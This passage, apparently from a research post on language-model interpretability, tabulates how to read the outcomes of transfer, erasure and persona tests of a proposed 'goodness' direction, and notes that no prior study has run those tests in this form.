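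| The direction succeeds before and after the erasure, and moves ratings of betrayal much more than a harm vector does | A direction that covers more than harm |
| The direction succeeds, but also separates cheerful from sad texts or correct from incorrect grammar | Emotional tone or general approval |
| The direction succeeds, but its scores reverse when the model adopts an evil persona | The model's preferences, or the persona's moral opinions |

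Results can also differ between kinds of wrong. If a direction transfers to cheating but not to betrayal, the harm-only hypothesis is false, but the direction still doesn't cover betrayal.

Nobody appears to have run any of the three tests in this form on a proposed goodness direction. Xu and colleagues tested transfer between parts of ETHICS, but not from harmful to harmless wrongs. Cho and colleagues intervened on morality to see how grammar and price ratings changed, but nobody has erased harm to see what remains of a goodness direction. The steering studies used vectors for separate moral foundations or ethical theories, and none compared a goodness vector with a harm vector. Cho and colleagues' morality vector would be a good place to start, because it has already passed the grammar check and its scores correlate with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios.
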